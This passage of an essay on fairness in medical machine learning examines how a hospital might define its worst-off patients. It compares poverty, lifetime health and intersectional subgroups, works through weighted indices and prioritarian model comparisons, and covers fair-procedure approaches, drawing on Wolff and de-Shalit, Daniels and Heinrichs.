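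In *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, Gasdaglis and Madva trace the worry about ever finer subgroups through law and social science. If Black men and Black women experience racism so differently that nobody can generalise about Black people, then rich and poor Black women also differ too much for anyone to generalise about Black women, and so on. In one of their examples, twelve Asian-American women sue for harassment. Their employer replies that they cannot have suffered the same discrimination, because some are of Vietnamese and others of Chinese descent, and some are middle-class and others working-class. If courts accepted this reasoning, intersectionality, which was meant to help Black women in court, would defeat almost every group claim.

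Even an individual can be divided further. Gasdaglis and Madva imagine a woman called Reema, whose interests differ depending on whether she is employed or unemployed, young or old, single or married.

Their solution is to treat intersectionality as an instruction to keep looking for differences that reveal injustice, not as a law that every category must differ from every other. Evidence is then needed to tell whether a further division reveals anything. They describe an experiment by the sociologist David Pedulla, in which people suggested salaries for invented job applicants. Participants offered less to a straight Black man or a gay white man than to a straight white man, but did not offer less to a gay Black man. Dividing by both race and sexuality was worthwhile in this case because it showed that a second disadvantage does not always leave someone worse off.

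Kong (2022) replies that intersections break up a group only if we think of an identity such as "Black" as fixed. People who face different forms of racism can still have a common interest in ending it.

The hospital can apply Gasdaglis and Madva's advice to the 100 Black women in need, of whom its model finds 65. Suppose the auditor divides them by whether they have diabetes, and the model finds 33 of the 50 who do and 32 of the 50 who do not. That division adds nothing, so the auditor can drop it. The auditor then divides them by language and learns that the model finds 62 of the 80 who speak English at home but only 3 of the other 20. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, even with 20 patients, and a remedy such as interpreters at appointments might help. The hospital should then check whether the model also misses white patients who speak little English. If it does, language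 matters more than the combination of race and gender.

Measures like sensitivity are rates across a group and cannot describe a single patient's chances, so subgroups have to be much larger than one person. Each patient still has a claim to proper care, which the hospital can meet by letting her ask for a place and having a doctor review her case.

Income and health are different because each person has an income and a state of health whether or not anyone assigns her to a group. With subgroups, the hospital has to choose its groups before it can identify the worst-off. If it ranks patients by income or lifetime health, it can identify the worst-off individually and needs groups only to test how well a model serves them. The poorest fifth of its 10,000 patients are 2,000 people, enough for a reliable score on most measures. The hospital would still have to look within that fifth for people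 like the villagers, but a patient like Nina, ill since birth, would be on the list of people in the worst health whatever categories it chose.

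## What can be done when the definitions disagree?

Suppose a hospital lists its poorest patients, its least healthy patients, and the subgroup its model serves worst. Many patients will be on only one list. The managers could start with patients who are on all three, combine the measures into one index, give more weight to benefits for patients who are worse off, or set up a fair procedure and accept the result.

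### Starting where the definitions agree

In *Disadvantage* (2007), the political philosophers Wolff and de-Shalit accept that poverty, illness and isolation can't be measured on a single scale, but argue that people who do badly in one respect tend to do badly in others. This clustering happens partly because some disadvantages cause others, as when a criminal record keeps someone out of work. If clustering is strong, a government can identify the least advantaged without deciding whether poverty is worse than illness.

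Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people, and professionals who work with them, in Britain and Israel to find out which disadvantages matter most. The interviewees broadly agreed that six things matter most, including staying alive, bodily health, a sense of belonging and control over one's surroundings. Wolff and de-Shalit then searched existing research for people who lack several of these at once. Richard Wilkinson and Michael Marmot had reported that people in insecure jobs were 2.5 times as likely to have poor mental health as people in secure ones. Among white Americans of the same age, the death rate was twice as high for the socially isolated as for the well connected. In the Chicago heat wave of 1995, which killed 739 people, more than a fifth of the victims died alone. Many were old people in high-crime areas who were afraid to open a window.

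Wolff and de-Shalit call this evidence suggestive rather than definitive. It shows that some disadvantages go together, but it doesn't show that the same people come last on every measure. The Australian Institute of Family Studies cites the objection that some people on low incomes are doing well in the rest of their lives. The University of Oxford's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Index 2025* reports that 887 million of the world's 1.1 billion poorest people, nearly 80 per cent, face extreme heat, flooding, drought or air pollution. This is evidence of clustering only if the share is lower among everyone else.

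Even when poverty and poor health are strongly linked, the two definitions can disagree about many patients. The poorest fifth of the hospital's 10,000 patients and the least healthy fifth each contain 2,000 people. If income and health were unrelated, about 400 people would be in both groups. If instead 40 per cent of the poorest fifth were also among the least healthy, compared with 15 per cent of other patients, 800 people would be in both groups and 2,400 in only one. The two definitions would then agree on a quarter of the people whom either would pick.

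If the care programme has 500 places, the managers could fill them all from those 800. Everyone accepts that the 800 are among the worst-off, but some would still object to putting them first. Nina, who has been ill since birth, would lose her place if her family were rich, and it might go to someone who only just qualified for both lists. A manager who ranks people by health alone would think that a mistake.

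It may be easier to agree on remedies than on who is worst off. For instance, correcting the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied helps patients who are sicker than their bills suggest, including many in the group it served worst. People can support that change without choosing between the two definitions. Evening phone calls would also help patients who miss daytime calls, whichever definition they fall under.

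Wolff and de-Shalit think disagreement about who is worst off can be a good sign. They want governments to break up clusters of disadvantage until nobody can say who is worst off overall, and they regard a society like that as reasonably equal. In the invented hospital, a different group comes last on each of the three measures, but "everyone else" comes first on all three. Advantage still clusters there even though disadvantage does not, so the hospital's managers should not take the disagreement as a sign of equality.

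### Combining the measures in an index

The best-known attempt to combine several kinds of disadvantage is the Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes with an Oxford research group. A household counts as either deprived or not deprived on each of the index's ten indicators.

| Dimension | Indicators | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition, child mortality | 1/6 |
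| Education | Years of schooling, school attendance | 1/6 |
| Standard of living | Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing, assets | 1/18 |

A household's score is the sum of the weights of the indicators on which it is deprived, and its members count as poor if the score is at least a third. By that test, UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) found 1.2 billion poor people among the 6.3 billion in 108 countries, or 18.9 per cent. More than half of the poor were children. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports 51.5 million more poor people than in the previous update.

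The choice of weights is a judgement. A household with one undernourished child and another out of school scores 2/6, which makes it poor. A household that cooks with wood and has no electricity, safe water or decent toilet scores 4/18 and does not count as poor. The recent death of a child adds as much to the score as having nobody at home who completed six years of school. Giving each dimension a third of the total is easy to explain, but someone who cared most about early death would choose different weights.

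The cutoff creates a problem for anyone who wants to put the worst-off first. A country's index is the average of all its people's scores, with scores below the cutoff counted as zero. Suppose a government can bring electricity to one of two households of the same size, one scoring 15/18 and the other, which is less poor, scoring 6/18. The first household's score would fall by 1/18. The second's would drop below the cutoff and count as zero, a fall of 6/18. Connecting the less poor household therefore improves the index six times as much. Wolff and de-Shalit object to thresholds in general because a government that concentrates on getting people across a line may neglect those who are far from crossing it.

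A hospital could build an index without a cutoff. In the next table, each measure is rescaled to run from 0 for the worst group to 1 for the best. For example, the low-income group's 62 healthy years become 0.63, because 62 is 63 per cent of the way from 45 to 72. The last two columns are simple averages.

| Group | Income | Healthy years | Sensitivity now | Income and health | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
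| Low-income | 0 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Sickest | 0.51 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Small intersectional subgroup | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Everyone else | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an index weights income and health equally, the sickest are the worst-off. In the same data, the low-income group is the worst-off once income's weight passes about 0.55. If the index also includes the model's sensitivity and weights all three equally, the small subgroup is the worst-off.

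Equal weights also imply some odd trade-offs. The gap between the best and worst groups is 41,000 in annual income, 27 healthy years and 30 points of sensitivity, and the index counts these gaps equally. This makes one healthy year worth about 1,500 a year in income, which may be reasonable, but it also makes one point of sensitivity worth 0.9 healthy years. That is unreasonable, because missing one more in every hundred of a group's patients in need does not take most of a year of good health from each member. Sensitivity matters here mainly because it affects health, so it seems better to leave it out of the index and use the index to judge changes in sensitivity.

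Scaling by the best and worst groups is also a problem, because a change in one group can reorder the others. Suppose income has a weight of 0.6, so that the low-income group is the worst-off. If the income of "everyone else" doubles to 110,000 and nothing else changes, the index for the sickest falls from 0.31 to 0.13, and they become the worst-off. A rise in richer people's income should not decide whether the poor or the sick come first. Fixed end points, chosen in advance, would prevent this.

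Wolff and de-Shalit suggest that a government collect, say, twenty sets of weights by public consultation, rank fifty social groups under each, and see which groups are almost always near the bottom, without looking for one correct set of weights. They compare the task to scoring a decathlon. Someone might value shot-putting enough to rank an expert shot-putter above an athlete who is far better at the other nine events, but few people would agree, so the all-rounder wins under nearly every sensible scoring system.

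In the hospital, this test rules out the small subgroup, which is never the lowest however the managers weight income against health. It doesn't decide between the poor and the sickest, because weights of 50 and 60 per cent for income give different answers, and neither weight is unreasonable.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) raises a deeper objection to indices, that justice does not fit into a single mathematical objective. It separates rights, which no gain elsewhere can offset, from aspects of performance that people may trade against one another. In an index, a high income could cancel out a refusal of care on grounds of race. Rawls ranked liberties and fair opportunity above the difference principle for similar reasons. The hospital could respect this distinction by keeping non-discrimination and a minimum standard of care outside the index, and using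 the index only to divide what remains.

Wolff and de-Shalit think governments can't act on the view that illness and poverty are not comparable, because they have to set budgets anyway, and if philosophers offer no way to compare the two, lobbyists will. They add that few people need an overall index. A nurse deciding whom to see next needs details about her patients, but the board that chooses the hospital's software has to compare groups who are badly off in different ways.

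### Weighting every gain

Prioritarians don't need to identify a worst-off group, because they give a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is. Winters, Venkatapuram and colleagues (2020), in *Prioritarian principles for digital health in low resource settings*, explain the idea with an example that Parfit took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A father can move to the city, where his disabled child would get specialist care, or to a suburb, where his other child, who is healthy, would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. A prioritarian can still choose the city, because the disabled child is worse off.

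Winters and colleagues want designers of health technology in poorer countries to reason this way. They complain that donors prize the number of people reached, even though it costs more to reach poor women confined to their homes than men in workplaces. Suppose the same money could help either 100 men or 60 women, and each person would benefit equally. A donor who wants to help the most people would choose the men, but one who gives the women's gains more than 1.67 times as much weight would choose the women.

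The hospital can weight each group by one minus its score on the income-and-health index, so that the groups with the lowest scores count most. The table assumes that each group has 100 patients who need the care programme, and shows how many more or fewer of them each model finds than the current model does.

| Group | Weight | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 0.69 | +8 | 0 | −2 |
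| Sickest | 0.74 | 0 | +8 | −1 |
| Small intersectional subgroup | 0.42 | +1 | +1 | +15 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Extra patients found | | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Weighted total | | 5.9 | 6.4 | 4.1 |

Model 3 finds the most extra patients, but most of them come from a group that is fairly well off in income and health. When the gains are weighted, Model 2 ranks first and Model 3 last.

These weights are extreme, since a gain for "everyone else" counts for nothing. But Model 2 also wins with weaker priority for the sickest. If the weights still fall in a straight line as the index rises, Model 2 overtakes Model 3 once a patient from the sickest group counts for about a third more than one from "everyone else". The public gave much stronger priority in the survey by Ottersen and colleagues, where the median weight for people with the least lifetime health was more than three times the weight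 for those with the most.

Model 3's lead in the unweighted count is also fragile, because it depends on groups of equal size. If 900 people in "everyone else" needed the programme, Model 3 would miss 18 more of them than the current model does and would find six fewer patients overall.

Models 1 and 2 are harder to separate. Each finds one more patient from the subgroup and eight more from the group it favours, so the choice depends on whether the poor or the sickest have the lower index. Model 1 scores higher whenever income's weight is above 0.55. The definitions still disagree, but less is at stake. With income's weight at 0.5, Model 2 scores 6.4 and Model 1 scores 5.9. At 0.6, Model 1 scores 6.4 and Model 2 scores 6.0. A manager who picked the wrong model at either weight would lose less than a tenth of the weighted benefit. The loss may not be so small for someone who gives a single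 group absolute priority, because a small change in the weights can shift all of that priority to another group.

The managers also have to decide where to apply the weights. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) argues that a model should predict as accurately as it can for everyone, and that concern for the worse off belongs in the rule that allocates places. The hospital would predict each patient's need and then move poorer or sicker patients up the list by a stated amount. Staff could publish that amount and change it without retraining the model. This is more honest than using a model that favours some patients for reasons nobody can see. But if the model rates an ill villager as healthy because his records are sparse, a modest bonus for poverty will not bring him near the top of the list.

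### Settling it by a fair procedure

Starke, De Clercq and Elger (2021), in *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning*, suggest the difference principle as a condition that medical AI should meet. They concede that who counts as worse-off "will often be contentious". If people cannot resolve this by argument, they might still agree on a procedure for deciding.

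For such cases, Daniels and James Sabin developed a procedure called "accountability for reasonableness". It would require the hospital's managers to publish their reasons for choosing a model, let patients appeal, and accept outside or internal checks that they had done both.

In *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, Heinrichs describes two objections to the remaining condition, relevance, which requires reasons that fair-minded people would accept. Alex Friedman pointed out that people who accept the same reasons can still disagree about how much weight each deserves. In the hospital's case, everyone might agree that income and health both matter but disagree over 50 or 60 per cent. Gabriele Badano objected that the condition allows appeals to cost-effectiveness, which can sacrifice individuals for a greater total benefit. He wanted principles that nobody could reject if everyone was looking for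 principles that others would not reject either. This demanding standard could leave the hospital with no permissible choice.

Heinrichs draws a different objection from research on algorithms. A procedure can use only acceptable reasons and still have effects that the same fair-minded people would reject. American hospitals once allocated donated kidneys to gain the most QALYs from each organ, and race played no part in the rule. But well-matched kidneys last longer, most donors were white, and good tissue matches are more likely between people from the same population, so patients of colour received fewer kidneys. Giving less weight to matching corrected this but gained fewer QALYs. People who had debated only whether matching was a relevant reason would not have known they were making that trade-off.

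Algorithms often reveal how a rule affects different people, because researchers can run them on thousands of cases and count the results. Heinrichs therefore wants decision-makers to measure these effects before they adopt a rule. He compares AI to a measuring tape, whereas others have treated it as a hammer for putting a settled idea of justice into practice. His example is NarxCare, an American program that flags possible misuse of prescription drugs. It takes into account how many doctors patients see, how far they travel and whether they pay in cash, so it tends to flag rural, poor and underinsured people. That makes it a bad guide for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe painkillers, but it could show health officials who has trouble getting them.

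Some of the tools Heinrichs describes could also test the appeals condition. One estimates how hard it would be for people in each group to get a decision overturned. A hospital might give every patient the same right to ask for a second look, but the villagers would have to travel for a day to use it.

Heinrichs's amendment makes the procedure better informed, but it still requires a definition of the worst-off, because nobody can measure effects on different groups without first choosing the groups. He also acknowledges that researchers have often developed their measures without involving the people they measure. The hospital can partly address these problems by publishing results for all three lists, as the tables here do, rather than just one.

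Fritz and Cox (2020), in *Integrating philosophy, policy and practice*, propose a way to involve the people affected by British health policy in making it. A committee of patients, relatives, health workers and managers would argue for their own interests, with independent trustees speaking for anyone who cannot, such as infants. They would look for policies that none of them could reasonably reject, then check each one against principles drawn from Rawls, including the difference principle. The trustees are an improvement on ordinary consultation. But to check whether a policy benefits the worst-off, the committee would have to decide who they are or accept someone else's judgment.

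Winters and colleagues face the same circularity. They want the worst off to help design health technology, which means identifying them before the design begins. The simplest way out is to invite people who qualify under each definition: some of the poorest patients, some of the sickest, and some members of the subgroup that the model serves worst. They can then take part without first settling which definition is right. Their presence matters even if everyone tries hard to be impartial. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that a wealthy person who reasons behind a veil of ignorance still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy.

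*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose the principle an AI assistant should follow. Those who did not know which position they would occupy chose to put the worst-off first more often than those who did, and were more likely to stand by that choice on reflection. Concern for fairness, rather than political views or attitudes to risk, explained the difference. This is modest support for Rawls's conclusion that the worst-off should come first, but not for his argument that people would choose this out of caution.

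However, the participants did not have to decide who the worst-off were, because the experimenters had already done so. The same is true of an older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, which *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes. Groups of five students chose among four rules for distributing income, one of which was to make the lowest income as high as possible. The experimenters had divided their imaginary society into five income classes, so "worst-off" could only mean the class with the least money. To learn how people would settle the hospital's dispute, researchers would have to let them choose among the three models without knowing whether they would be poor, seriously ill or in the small subgroup.
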